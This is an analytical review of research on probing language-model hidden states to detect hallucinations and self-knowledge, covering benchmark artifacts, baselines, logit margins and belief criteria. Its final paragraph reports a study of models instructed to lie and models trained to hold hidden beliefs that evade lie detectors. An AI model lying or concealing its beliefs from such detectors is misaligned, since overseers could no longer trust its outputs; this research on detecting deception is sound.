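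It is also unclear whether *PARALLAX* always uses the two-answer format. A diagram shows both answers in the prompt, labelled as correct and hallucinated, but the methods section describes a prompt followed by one response. SAPLMA's score of 0.54 on HaluEval would be surprising if the prompt identified the correct answer. On Legal, the text baseline scored 0.89 while DRIFT and SAPLMA were close to chance. A high text-only score shows that the text contains a cue, but a given probe may not use it.

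### Who wrote HaluBench's answers

The best evidence for supervised probes in *PARALLAX* is their score of 0.91 on HaluBench. This score is not evidence of self-knowledge, because the models did not write the answers.

Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues (2024), in *Lynx*, built HaluBench to test whether a judge can tell that a passage supports an answer. About 10,000 of its roughly 15,000 items come from HaluEval, and another 4,000 come from four datasets on finance, medicine and reading comprehension. Half of these 4,000 items keep the original right answer, and in the other half GPT-4o subtly changed the answer to make it wrong. Only 900 items, about 6%, contain responses that other language models wrote freely, and these come from RAGTruth.

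About two thirds of HaluBench therefore comes from HaluEval, which Hussain and Kantarcioglu exclude from their conclusions because of its artifacts. Their text baseline scored 0.77 on HaluBench, although their diagram shows it at about 0.50 for datasets with free answers. When they tested DRIFT across datasets, it transferred best from HaluEval to HaluBench (0.725), as expected given the overlap.

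Other results also suggest that the probes on HaluBench detect a property of the text. DRIFT's score depended little on which model's hidden states it used. With Phi-4-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, it scored 0.90, almost the same as with Llama-3.3-70B. Models of such different sizes would make different errors if they generated their own answers, but a prewritten answer has the same label for every model. Training on just twenty examples also gave close to the maximum performance, which suggests that the probe uses a simple cue or a judgement that the model had already made.

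Answer length is a plausible cue to whether an answer is labeled correct. *How to Choose a Threshold for an Evaluation Metric* (2024) kept only the HaluBench answers with at least three tokens, which left 9,616, so more than a third of the answers have only one or two tokens. If most of these short answers are correct ones copied from HotpotQA, a classifier that uses only length would score well. The paper doesn't break the count down by label, but running a length-only baseline would take minutes.

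The probes could also be detecting the model's judgement of whether the passage supports the answer. When Ravi and colleagues gave Llama-3-70B the passage, question and answer and asked it to make this judgement, it was right 80% of the time. Its successor's hidden states probably contain a similar judgement whenever the prompt includes the passage. A probe that extracts it would be useful for checking documents, but it would be detecting errors in another writer's text rather than the model's own.

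The 0.91 may be too high in any case. Hussain and Kantarcioglu say they held out a fifth of each dataset for testing, which leaves 100 items for HaluBench. But their 95% interval for DRIFT, 0.889 to 0.938, is less than half as wide as 100 items would give, and about as wide as all 500 would give. If some of the scored items were also used in training, the result is inflated. In their transfer table, DRIFT scores 0.80 when trained and tested on HaluBench.

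Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, seem to depend more on the reading model's knowledge. SAPLMA's score ranged from 0.63 for Gemma-3-4b to 0.87 for Qwen2.5-72B, and a larger model is more likely to identify a misconception as false. For Llama-3.3-70B, however, DRIFT beat the text baseline by only 0.04. Hussain and Kantarcioglu treat any lead below 0.05 as a sign of an artifact, yet they count this one as a real internal signal.

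### What the RAGTruth scores can show

RAGTruth contains natural errors from several language models, and human annotators marked the unsupported parts of the responses. But Llama-3.3-70B didn't exist when the dataset appeared, so it generated none of them. If Llama was run on the existing responses, the labels mark other models' errors. If it generated new responses, the old labels describe different text, and even good detectors would score near chance.

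The claim that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 doesn't match the results either. A probe called PRISM scored 0.39, and activation variance scored 0.78, which would be the best result on the dataset by a wide margin. Hussain and Kantarcioglu don't explain why they leave out the 0.78 score. With 100 test responses, an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.06, so the scores inside the range are also compatible with a weak signal. RAGTruth may well be hard for probes, but this experiment doesn't establish that internal states carry almost no information about errors on the dataset.

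### Answering without the question

Long before these benchmarks, researchers tested datasets for unintended clues by withholding part of the input. If a predictor still succeeds without something it should need, the rest of the input must contain such clues. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) applied this test to multiple-choice exams in *Artifacts or Abduction* by giving four language models the answer options without the question.

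Balepur and colleagues used three datasets with four options per question: ARC (school science), MMLU and HellaSwag, in which the model picks a sensible continuation of a short text. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, accuracy was significantly above that of always choosing the most common letter. The largest gain was 0.33, for LLaMA-2 70B on HellaSwag, where accuracy reached 0.585. HellaSwag is the only one of the three with right answers written by people and wrong ones written by a model. They suggest that the difference in style may reveal the right answers.

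They then tested why the models succeeded. Memorised test questions didn't explain it, because accuracy fell to about the baseline when the prompts removed all useful information from the options. To see whether the right option could be identified without comparing it to the others, they asked each model to judge every option alone. A model scored 1/k on a question if it accepted the right option along with k − 1 others, 0 if it accepted only wrong options, and 0.25 if it accepted none. On ARC and MMLU, the models scored lower this way than when they saw all four options together, so they were also comparing options. On HellaSwag, two of the three models tested did better judging options one at a time.

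A probe that reads one answer per prompt can use only the clues in that answer, but a probe that reads both answers in the same prompt can also compare them.

Some of the models' success involved more than surface clues. Balepur and colleagues had LLaMA guess the missing question and then answer that question. Among 43 ARC cases in which it picked the right option and its guess was answerable, 42% of the guesses matched the original question in meaning. An answer-only predictor can therefore succeed by reasoning, so success by a more capable predictor is weaker evidence of stylistic clues.

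### The answer-only test

For a benchmark with prewritten answers, the equivalent test is to train a text classifier on the answers alone. The classifier should use the same labels and train-test split as the probe, and its AUROC should appear beside the probe's.

The classifier should be too simple to store many facts. One that uses word counts and length can learn that false answers tend to be full sentences, but it has no information about which highway runs through a Kentucky town. A large language model could classify "The Great Wall is visible from the Moon" as false without seeing the question, and its success would not be evidence of how the answer was made. This is a bigger problem for TruthfulQA, where many answers make sense on their own, than for HaluEval, where most are meaningless without the question.

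Both answers to a question must also be on the same side of the train-test split. Separating them may explain the 0.27 for activation variance on TruthfulQA. The right and false answers to a question share the same ten samples, so they have the same variance. If one answer is in the training data, the probe can memorise its label and give it to the other answer, for which that label is always wrong. Hussain and Kantarcioglu instead attribute the result to models repeating myths confidently, so that their sampled answers vary little. This is less likely, because a probe trained on labels would have learned that low variance indicates a myth.

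If the answer-only classifier scores close to 0.5, the probe's score probably doesn't come from simple cues in the answer's wording, though it could come from subtler ones. A high score from this classifier means the benchmark can't distinguish a probe that detects falsehood from one that detects who wrote the answer. Subtracting one AUROC from the other wouldn't solve this, for the same reasons it failed for questions.

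It is better to remove the cue when building the dataset. Balepur and colleagues advise producing right and wrong answers in the same way and recommend paired questions in which a small change swaps the right answer. For example, if one question is about the city with the Eiffel Tower and the other is about the city with the Colosseum, "Paris" and "Rome" can each be used once as the right answer and once as the wrong one. If every answer is used this way, a predictor given only the answers scores exactly 0.5. CH-Wang and colleagues' altered sources work similarly, since one source can support a response that another does not.

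Even a dataset with no such cues would test only whether a model recognises falsehoods in text it is given. Testing whether it detects its own errors requires answers it wrote itself. The same model then writes both the right and wrong answers, so a probe cannot predict errors by detecting who wrote the answer. But these answers do not come in pairs of one right and one wrong per question, so a probe can again use the question's topic or difficulty to predict errors.

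## A logic task built to remove surface cues

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, by Gnaneswar Villuri, Hashmath Shaik and Alex Doboli, measures how well shortcuts in the question and the answer's wording predict errors when models write their own answers to logic problems. It then blocks most of these shortcuts by giving the models a ready-made conclusion and asking only for YES or NO.

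### Conclusions with visible faults

In the first experiment, models received the premises of an argument and wrote the conclusion. Villuri and colleagues trained probes on the hidden states of the model that wrote each conclusion. Their control baseline used ten features of the visible text, covering its length, format and completeness.

They graded the conclusions both by counting keywords shared with the reference conclusion and by using two language-model judges. The judges agreed on at least 99% of the answers. The table gives AUROC in transfer tests.

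| Grading | Ten visible features | Probe on hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 0.870 | 0.856 |
| Judges, strict standard, 4B model | 0.947 | 0.818 |
| Judges, lenient standard, 4B model | 0.970 | 0.837 |

Combining the features with the hidden states brought no improvement, because these small models mostly failed by writing fragments or half of the conclusion, which a few counts can detect. A model that always wrote complete sentences would leave fewer such signs of its errors.

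Keyword grading marked 15.7% of the conclusions right, but only 5.5% met the judges' strict standard. By that standard, roughly 65% or more of the conclusions marked right were wrong. Keyword overlap depends on wording, so wording can bias both the grader and the probe, as length can. Testing on new problems doesn't expose this shared bias, because the same rule grades those answers too.

The low success rate also makes the judged scores imprecise. If the model wrote one conclusion for each of the collection's 600 problems, 33 of them (5.5%) would be right, and the probe's AUROC would have a standard error of about 0.045. The baseline's lead of 0.13 is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

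Kirin found that incomplete answers can distort labels in another way, because many answers had been labelled wrong only when the model ran out of tokens. On GSM8K's word problems, 60.6% of the looped model's answers counted as right with a limit of 224 tokens. With a limit of 448, 94.2% of the answers with a recognisable result were right.

Villuri and colleagues also tested probes on hidden states from before the model answered. Four measures of difficulty, including the number of premises, proof depth and prompt length, beat every probe in transfer. They don't give the scores, so the margin is unknown.

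In contrast, *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) uses programming tasks and predicts whether a model's first attempt will pass. A probe on the last token of the prompt reached an AUROC of 0.881, while prompt length alone reached 0.657. But prompt length is only one sign of difficulty, because a short prompt can ask for a hard algorithm. Adding other features of the task to the baseline could narrow the gap.

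Villuri and colleagues conclude that when a model writes freely, this kind of experiment can't show that its hidden states contain anything useful, because the visible text already explains the probe's success. They don't claim that the hidden states contain nothing useful.

### Valid conclusions and near-copies

Their second experiment uses arguments from Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Reasoning*, who had GPT-5 write 30 abstract proof structures and then express each one in 20 topics. One structure, in its weather version, has these premises:

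- Moisture is converging over the city.
- If moisture converges there, thunderclouds develop.
- If thunderclouds develop, heavy rain occurs.
- A cold front is passing the airport.
- Wherever a cold front passes, temperatures drop.

It follows that heavy rain occurs and temperatures drop at the airport. The finance version has the same logical form but is about loans and bonds.

Villuri and colleagues showed models the premises and a candidate conclusion, then asked whether the conclusion followed. Each of the 600 arguments appeared twice, once with its valid conclusion and once with a false one. A language model wrote the false conclusions by making a single change to the meaning of the valid ones, and the results were then checked independently. In the weather example, the change could be to negate the drop in temperature or to move it from the airport to the city.

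This design blocks several shortcuts. Every set of premises appears once with each label, so a predictor that uses only the premises scores exactly 0.5, even if it can detect their topic or difficulty. The labels come from the construction of the task, so they contain no grading errors. Every reply is one word, so a probe can't use differences in length or style.

The probe was a logistic classifier on one hidden state. Villuri and colleagues trained it on 29 proof structures, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this until they had tested all 30. The probe therefore couldn't succeed by memorising which conclusion goes with a particular structure. They also chose the layer using only the training structures, so the choice couldn't inflate the score.

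Qwen3-0.6B output YES for all 1,200 conclusions, so exactly half of its answers were right. A probe on its hidden states separated valid from false conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964 (95% interval 0.950 to 0.976). A baseline that measured word overlap between the conclusion and the premises scored 0.759, and a classifier on vectors from a frozen text encoder scored 0.642.

The signal was weak in the first four layers and nearly complete by layer 16. Villuri and colleagues take this as a sign that the model computes a judgement instead of copying a feature of the text. But judging whether the conclusion sounds plausible would also take several layers.

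Holding out proof structures also doesn't hold out the kinds of edit used to make conclusions false. Of the 600 false conclusions, 527 reverse a statement, for example by adding or removing "not". A probe can learn what such reversals look like from 29 structures and recognise them in the thirtieth.

### Removing the premises

Researchers found this problem earlier in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise). *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) found that a simple text classifier could label many hypotheses correctly without seeing the premise, and traced this to habits of the crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) ran the same test on ten datasets and recommended that every new dataset report the result.

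*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found similar traces in hypotheses written by language models. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses worked better on other models' hypotheses than on human ones, which suggests that the models' writing shares some patterns.

Villuri and colleagues therefore added 503 false conclusions generated by fixed rules instead of a language model. They also removed the premises from the prompt and probed the hidden states again, so the probe could succeed only by using the conclusion itself.

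A probe trained to detect validity may partly detect plausibility. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, asked models to judge syllogisms, which are short arguments with two premises. Qwen2.5-32B recognised every valid syllogism whose conclusion was true in the real world, but only 61% of those with a false conclusion. In the hidden states, the direction from "invalid" to "valid" had a cosine similarity of 0.48 to 0.64 with the plausibility direction, which runs from "false" to "true". For two unrelated concepts, the similarity was between −0.17 and 0.13. Adding the plausibility direction to the hidden states could also reverse a model's judgement of validity.

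The control confirmed this. The probe scored 0.962 with the right premises, but it still scored 0.817 with no premises and 0.828 with premises from a different argument. The table shows the results for each edit.

| Edit | False conclusions | Probe with premises | Probe without premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negating the main clause | 329 | 0.994 | 0.933 |
| Reversing a statement | 527 | 0.985 | not reported |
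| Changing "some" to "all" | 106 | 0.975 | not reported |
| Swapping who does what to whom | 46 | 0.917 | 0.592 |
| Exchanging parts of two joined statements | 27 | 0.864 | not reported |
| Substituting another person or thing | 68 | 0.76 to 0.81 | not reported |

Negated conclusions are easy to detect without the premises, perhaps because a proof rarely ends in a negative statement or because the negation makes a sentence sound odd. The conclusion alone reveals more than the word-overlap and encoder baselines detected, since both scored below 0.817. A text classifier fine-tuned on the conclusions, like the one Kirin used, would have been a stronger baseline.

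Role swaps give the best evidence that the probe uses the premises. The true and false versions contain essentially the same words and both are grammatical, so it is hard to tell which is true from the conclusion alone. The probe scored 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 in the control without them. Only 46 conclusions have this edit, so the lower score has a standard error of about 0.04, but the difference of 0.32 is far larger.

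A predictor could use the premises without following the logic, by checking whether phrases in the conclusion also appear in the premises. For example, if a manager approves an engineer's request in one premise, a conclusion with the roles reversed contains a phrase that appears nowhere in the premises. Measuring overlap in short phrases, as well as single words, would show how often this shortcut works.

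### A maze with no clues in the answer

Villuri and colleagues built a second task to remove plausibility altogether. An ant starts at the origin of a grid and follows instructions such as "move 3 units left; move 2 units up". The model must say whether the ant ends at a given position.

Each false position is the true endpoint of another path with the same number of steps, so across the whole set each position appears equally often as a right and a wrong answer. Balepur and colleagues' paired questions would use "Paris" and "Rome" in much the same way. A probe given only the position scored 0.500.

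Qwen3-0.6B again replied YES every time. On paths of two or three steps, the probe reached 0.704, so the model's hidden states contained some information about whether the position fitted the path. On paths of four to six steps, the probe reached 0.581. With 1,600 trials the standard error is only about 0.015, so a weak signal is more likely than none, although Villuri and colleagues say there was essentially nothing to find.

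The 0.500 rules out clues in the position alone, but not simple matches between the position and the moves. The two moves in the example end at (−3, 2), which contains the same two numbers as the moves. Checking for matching numbers would often identify the right position on short paths without tracking the ant. A baseline that counts matching numbers could test whether this accounts for the 0.704.

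### What the output already contains

Even a probe that detects validity may not need the hidden states. The model's output contains more information than its one-word reply, and Villuri and colleagues use that information as another control baseline.

A model chooses its reply by computing a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Each token has its own fixed vector u, and its logit is the dot product of u with the final hidden state h. If only YES and NO compete, the choice depends on the difference between their logits, called the margin:

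m = logit(YES) − logit(NO) = (u_YES − u_NO)·h

The reply is YES if the margin m is above zero and NO if it is below. The margin also equals log(p(YES) / p(NO)), so anyone with the two probabilities can calculate it without access to a hidden state.

The reply shows only the sign of the margin m. If a valid conclusion has a margin of 3.4 and a false one has a margin of 2.5, the model replies YES to both, although it gives the valid one more support. Ranking the conclusions by m preserves this difference.

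For Qwen3-0.6B, this ranking had an AUROC of 0.887, with no training. The model's replies were uninformative because the margin was positive for every conclusion, valid or false. The average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero.

Moving the cutoff recovered most of the lost accuracy. Villuri and colleagues replaced zero with a threshold τ, so the answer was YES only if m > τ. They fitted τ on 29 structures and tested it on the thirtieth, as they had done with the probe. The fitted value was about 2.93, and accuracy rose from 50% to 81.0%. Using the median margin as the threshold worked equally well and required no labels, only the knowledge that half of the conclusions are valid.

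An accuracy of 81% is about the most that this ranking allows. If the margins for valid and false conclusions follow normal curves of equal spread,

best accuracy = Φ(z / √2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve below x, and z is the point at which that share equals the AUROC. For an AUROC of 0.887, the formula gives 80%. Moving the threshold can't improve the order of the conclusions, so any further gain requires better information.

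Adding four worked examples to the prompt had nearly the same effect as fitting the threshold. The examples moved the average margin to almost zero and raised accuracy to 81.4%, while the AUROC of the margin changed only from 0.880 to 0.893. Letting the model reason for up to 2,048 tokens raised accuracy to 90.2%, higher than any threshold on the original margins could have achieved. The reasoning probably added information that wasn't available when the model had to answer immediately.

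The offset varies with the prompt. Across 90 combinations of model, wording, answer labels and option order, accuracy fell as the average margin moved away from zero, with a rank correlation of −0.93. Instruction tuning didn't create the offset, because the base version of Qwen3-0.6B already had one.

Some failures can't be repaired this way. When the prompt replaced YES and NO with arbitrary letters, the margin's AUROC for Qwen3-4B fell as low as 0.03. The margin ranked almost every pair in the wrong order, apparently because the model had mixed up the letters' meanings. A probe would far outperform this margin, but so would the same margin with its sign reversed. A fair comparison therefore needs answer labels that the model uses correctly.

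### How much the probe adds

The probe still outperformed the margin, but its lead shrank in larger models.

| Measure | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of free replies | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy when only YES or NO is possible | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy with fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
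| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Probe's extra AUROC | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

Villuri and colleagues infer that the output logits already contain most of what researchers call hidden knowledge. The table supports this for the logic task, but the fall in the probe's gain from 0.076 to 0.008 exaggerates how much its contribution shrinks, because the 8B model's margin already scores close to 1. The probe closes about two thirds of the remaining gap to 1 for the smallest model and a little under half for the largest. The share for the largest model is uncertain, because the 95% interval for its gain extends down almost to zero.

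The 8B model's improvement from 84.8% to 94.2% also has a different cause from the 0.6B model's. In 113 of its 1,200 free replies, the 8B model used neither YES nor NO, and these counted as errors. Restricting it to those two words gave 94.3% with the threshold still at zero, so fitting the threshold did not help.

Comparing the probe with the margin helps diagnose uninformative replies. If both score well, the cutoff is probably the problem. If only the probe scores well, the model has information that its output doesn't rank correctly. If both are near chance, the linear probe has found no signal, though a more flexible classifier might.

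### From supplied conclusions to factual errors

The output-logit baseline is easy to apply to factual questions. A researcher can show the model its answer, ask whether the answer is right, and compare the logits of the two possible replies. A probe that doesn't beat this baseline gives no reason to examine the model's hidden states.

But the finding that the logits contain nearly everything may not carry over. When Gekhman and colleagues ranked candidate answers, they included a very similar baseline, the probability that the model replies "True" when asked to verify an answer. They tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The probe beat every output-based score, by a relative 14% for Llama and 57% for Gemma.

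A misplaced threshold can't explain those gaps, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change the ranking. Part of the probe's lead may come from its training on labelled answers, but the gaps are still a reason not to assume that the logic result holds for facts recalled from memory.

Facts and proofs also differ in what a reader can check. Everything needed to judge a conclusion in the logic task is in the prompt, so any sufficiently capable reader can work out the label. Villuri and colleagues report that a probe using the hidden states of Phi-3.5-mini, a Microsoft model, reached 0.990 on the same conclusions. (They describe training it on Qwen3-0.6B and applying it to Phi. A logistic probe can't transfer directly, because the models' hidden states have 1,024 and 3,072 numbers, so they probably trained it on Phi's states for the same proofs.)

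Qwen3-0.6B always replied YES, so it was wrong exactly when the conclusion was false, and the same labels record both validity and Qwen's errors. A probe on Phi's hidden states predicted those errors better than a probe on Qwen's own (AUROC 0.990 versus 0.964). By the standard of the external-probe experiments, Qwen's states therefore gave no advantage in predicting its own mistakes. They still showed that Qwen had processed the argument well enough to distinguish many true conclusions from false ones, even though it replied YES to all of them.

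For the larger models, validity and correctness are different labels. Qwen3-4B gave 82 wrong replies, some to valid conclusions and some to false ones. A probe trained on validity was right in 52 of those cases (63.4%). Its overall accuracy was 95.0%, so it was also wrong in about 30 cases where the model was right. Using disagreement between the probe and the model as an error alarm would therefore catch 52 of the 82 errors and raise about 30 false alarms.

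This is the closest the paper comes to detecting a model's own errors. A text baseline can't easily explain the result, since the model itself had misjudged the same text. But a probe on another model's hidden states might detect as many of the 82 errors, and Villuri and colleagues don't report that comparison.

All of these results come from artificial problems in English and models with at most 8 billion parameters. The models also judged conclusions supplied to them. When a model answers a factual question, it produces the answer itself, and the process that produced a false answer may also lead the model to accept it. The 4B model's errors on supplied conclusions can't show how often that happens.

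## What a probe must show before we say the model knows it is wrong

Qwen3-0.6B replied YES to every conclusion in the logic task, while a probe on its hidden states separated the valid conclusions from the false ones. Saying that the model knew which conclusions were false combines four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Errors are predictable | The probe beats chance on held-out questions with accurate labels |
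| Hidden states add to a control baseline | The baseline's features and the hidden states together predict better than the features alone |
| The addition is specific to this model | The gain remains when the baseline also includes other models' hidden states |
| The model uses the information | Changing the signal inside the model changes its behaviour in the appropriate way |

A high AUROC shows only that errors are predictable, not that the hidden states contain model-specific information or that the model uses the information the probe detects. Neither of those last two claims implies the other. A model can use information that any reader could extract from the question, and its hidden states can contain model-specific information that never affects its output.

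### Measuring what the hidden states add

Most of the experiments so far compared the score of a probe on hidden states with the score of a separate baseline. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, point out that this comparison can mislead when the two predictors rely on different information. In their example, the task is to predict a word's part of speech. A baseline that sees only the word does well, because most words have only one common part of speech. A representation containing only the part-of-speech information that the word itself doesn't provide would score worse than the baseline, even though everything in it would be new.

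Their alternative trains one predictor on the baseline's features and another on those features plus the hidden states. The result is the drop in prediction loss:

added information = H(Y | B) − H(Y | B, h)

Here Y is the correctness label, B is the baseline's features and h is the hidden state. H is the lowest average loss that a chosen kind of predictor, such as a logistic classifier, can achieve using the inputs after the bar. The loss on one answer, in bits, is −log₂ of the probability the predictor gave to the true label. A predictor that gives an answer a 0.8 chance of being right has a loss of 0.32 bits if the answer is right and 2.32 bits if the answer is wrong.

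The invented model answered 80 of 100 science questions and 30 of 100 history questions correctly. Suppose its hidden states contain a yes-or-no signal of successful recall, present for half of the questions on each topic. The model gets 48 of 50 science questions and 25 of 50 history questions right when the signal is present, and 32 of 50 and 5 of 50 right when it is absent.

| Information given to the predictor | Average loss in bits |
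|---|---|
| None | 0.99 |
| Recall signal | 0.90 |
| Topic | 0.80 |
| Topic and recall signal | 0.66 |

Adding the recall signal to the topic lowers the loss by 0.14 bits, even though topic alone predicts better than the signal alone. A direct comparison of the two would miss what the hidden states add.

Even when a baseline matches or beats a probe, the hidden states may therefore still contain information about errors that the baseline lacks. Kirin's harder logic questions may be an example, since the baseline and the probe tied but did better together, though the interval for the gain just included zero. Finding no gain would show only that this kind of predictor, with this much training data, found nothing useful in the hidden states beyond what the baseline already captured.

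A weak baseline causes the opposite mistake. It overstates what the hidden states add, because the measure accounts only for the features a researcher included. Real hidden states would almost certainly reveal the topic as well as the recall signal. If the baseline left out topic, the hidden states would appear to add 0.33 bits, of which topic accounts for 0.19. If the recall signal mostly reflected how famous the subject is, adding page views to the baseline would also remove much of the remaining 0.14 bits.

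Losses have an advantage over AUROC here because the contributions add up. Topic contributes 0.19 bits and the signal 0.14, for a total of 0.33. But the split depends on which is added first. If the signal came first, it would contribute 0.10 bits and topic 0.23.

Conditional probing can also change comparisons between layers. For parts of speech in ELMo, Hewitt and colleagues found by simple subtraction that the first contextual layer beat the word-only baseline by 0.20 bits and the second by 0.16. With conditional probing, the gains were 0.22 and 0.20. Much of the second layer's apparent deficit arose because it retained less information about word identity, which the baseline already supplied. A correctness probe's score could similarly fall in later layers if those layers represent the topic less clearly.

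The hidden state at the end of a question is a fixed function of the text and the model's weights, so a predictor with unlimited computing power could, in principle, learn to reproduce that function from the text alone. This limits what "specific to this model" can mean. Hewitt and colleagues therefore define information by what a limited kind of predictor can extract. If the predictor were unlimited, an encrypted document would count as containing as much information about its topic as the readable version.

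Information is therefore specific to a model only relative to certain outsiders, and other language models are the strictest comparison researchers have tried. They can test whether information is model-specific by adding another model's hidden states to B and checking whether the target model's hidden states still lower the loss. On current evidence, the model-specific part is small, around 0.02 AUROC for factual questions in Ashuach and colleagues' disagreement subsets.

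### Human feelings of knowing also rest on cues

Research on human memory gives a defender of probes good reason to question the assumption behind the shortcut criticism, that reading a cue is different from self-knowledge.

People who can't recall a name can often judge, better than chance, whether they would recognise it. In *How Do We Know That We Know?*, Koriat (1993) argued that they do this by trying to retrieve the answer and judging by how much comes to mind and how easily. He rejected the idea of an internal monitor that detects whether the answer is in memory without retrieving it. Since people can't directly check whether the fragments that come to mind are correct, wrong fragments should strengthen the feeling of knowing just as right ones do.

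To test this, Koriat had people memorise strings of four letters, such as TLBN, and later report as many letters as they could. They then rated their feeling of knowing and took a recognition test. Earlier experiments had forced people to fill every position and counted only the correct letters. This hid the effect of wrong letters by treating people as if they could tell which of their letters were right. Koriat concluded from this and two further experiments that the evidence challenges the idea of privileged access.

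Koriat's theory also explains why the feeling is usually accurate. Most of what people retrieve is correct, so a rule as crude as "I know it if anything comes to mind" works well. He writes that the accuracy of such judgments is "more telling about memory performance than about metamemory performance". Suppose someone recalls nothing for 40 of 100 questions and answers the other 60, getting 54 right. Counting the blanks as wrong, the rule would predict correctness with an AUROC of 0.93. Among the 60 answers alone it would score 0.5, because it makes the same prediction for all of them.

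The feeling of knowing misleads people when the wrong information comes to mind. In an earlier study, Koriat asked people to match pairs of English antonyms with their translations in unfamiliar languages. A stronger feeling of knowing went with higher accuracy on items that most people got right, but with lower accuracy on items that most people got wrong. *Metamemory*, Koriat's 1998 chapter, describes the cues as rules of thumb that generally work but sometimes give people a feeling of knowing that doesn't match what they know.

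Familiarity with the terms of the question also matters. *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics* (Koriat and Levy-Sadot, 2001) proposes that this familiarity acts early, and that the amount of information that comes to mind acts later, and only if the question seems familiar enough.

Seo and colleagues contrast language models with people, who can recognise when they lack knowledge, and they cite Koriat's cues to explain how people do it. But if people assess their knowledge from cues, it seems unfair to dismiss a language model's familiarity signal as a mere cue.

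The reply shows that self-assessment doesn't require direct access to the truth, but it doesn't justify counting shortcuts based on the question as self-assessment. Any reader can see a question's topic, whereas whether an answer comes to mind is a fact about one person's memory. Someone who predicts my errors from the topic has learned about my record, and if I could do only the same, I would have no special access to my own knowledge. A model's internal signs of recall could count as self-assessment, but its recognition that a question is about history could not.

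In practice, the boundary is less clear, because the same questions tend to bring answers to most people's minds. *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing* describes a study that sorted general-knowledge questions by how readily they elicited answers and by how often those answers were correct. People had a stronger feeling of knowing for questions that elicited answers more readily, independently of how well they recognised the answers. An outsider with such a list could partly predict a person's feeling of knowing without access to that person's memory. Language models trained on similar text probably also share many recall failures.

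A cue that responds to how much the model recalls, true or false, also fails on wrong answers about familiar subjects. A person who is sure that Sydney is the capital of Australia has recalled something, and so has a model that says Obama was born in Chicago. Cheang and colleagues' probes were much worse at detecting errors of this kind. People make the same mistake, so the failure doesn't show that models lack an ability humans have. But such a cue is at best a feeling of knowing, not knowledge that the answer is wrong.

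### When a readable signal counts as a belief

For a model to know that its answer is wrong, it must represent the answer as false while giving it. A correctness label can't establish this, because it records only whether the answer is false. Suppose a model has learned that Obama was born in Chicago, gives that answer, and has nothing inside it that represents the claim as false. A probe that read the model's beliefs perfectly would mark the answer "true" and be scored as mistaken. If a probe marks the answer "wrong", it can't be doing so by reading the model's belief about Obama's birthplace.

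Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask when a signal inside a model deserves to be called a belief. They propose four criteria, which a signal can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: the signal is mostly right about matters on which the model should have true beliefs.
- Coherence: it respects logic and stays the same when a sentence is reworded.
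- Uniformity: the same method of reading it works across subjects.
- Use: the model relies on it, in the way one would rely on a belief, to decide what to output.

Accuracy is the criterion that probe papers usually test. Researchers need statements whose truth nobody disputes, but the true ones also share other properties, such as being widely believed and easy to verify online. A probe that detected "true and commonly believed" would pass the test but fail on a true claim that few people accept.

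The same philosophers had already shown that an accurate probe can fail badly on coherence. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's classifier for LLaMA 30b. Its accuracy was 81% to 83%, depending on the layer, on a set of scientific facts not used in training. Accuracy fell to between 37% and 41% on negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

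A probe that ignored the word "not" would have scored about 18%, because negation would have made nearly all of its correct judgments wrong. The actual score was between that and chance, so negation had some effect on the probe, but far too little. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53–60%.

Coherence doesn't identify beliefs by itself either. Levinstein and Herrmann also tested a method by Burns and colleagues, which trains a probe without any truth labels. The probe reads a statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻, and training minimises

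(1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first part of the loss is small when the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1, as they should. The second part keeps the probe from giving both a probability of 0.5. On LLaMA 30b, the probes achieved a low loss but were right only 50% to 57% of the time. In two of the three layers, they had learned to detect negation. At the last layer, for example, they gave an average probability of 0.97 to statements without a negation and 0.04 to negated ones, whether or not the statements were true.

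Few studies have tested correctness probes for consistency. A probe that flags an answer as wrong should still flag it when the question is reworded. If it rejects "Chicago" as the answer to "Where was Barack Obama born?", it also shouldn't accept the statement "Barack Obama was born in Chicago." Researchers could check both with existing datasets.

Most of the evidence counts against uniformity. Orgad and colleagues' probes transferred mainly between similar tasks, and Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' trivia direction did little better than chance on mathematical word problems. Herrmann and Levinstein treat uniformity as a practical requirement, which better methods might help to meet. A model could track truth differently for each subject. It would then have beliefs of a sort, but no single representation that a probe trained on trivia could read across all subjects.

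Work on lie detection tests belief more directly, because researchers try to get a model to assert what it represents as false. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) first instructed 31 open models to lie. Four kinds of detector, including two probes on hidden states, generally did better on more capable models. Cooney then tested the detectors on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs, which their written reasoning revealed. Every detector based on hidden states or token probabilities did much worse on these models.

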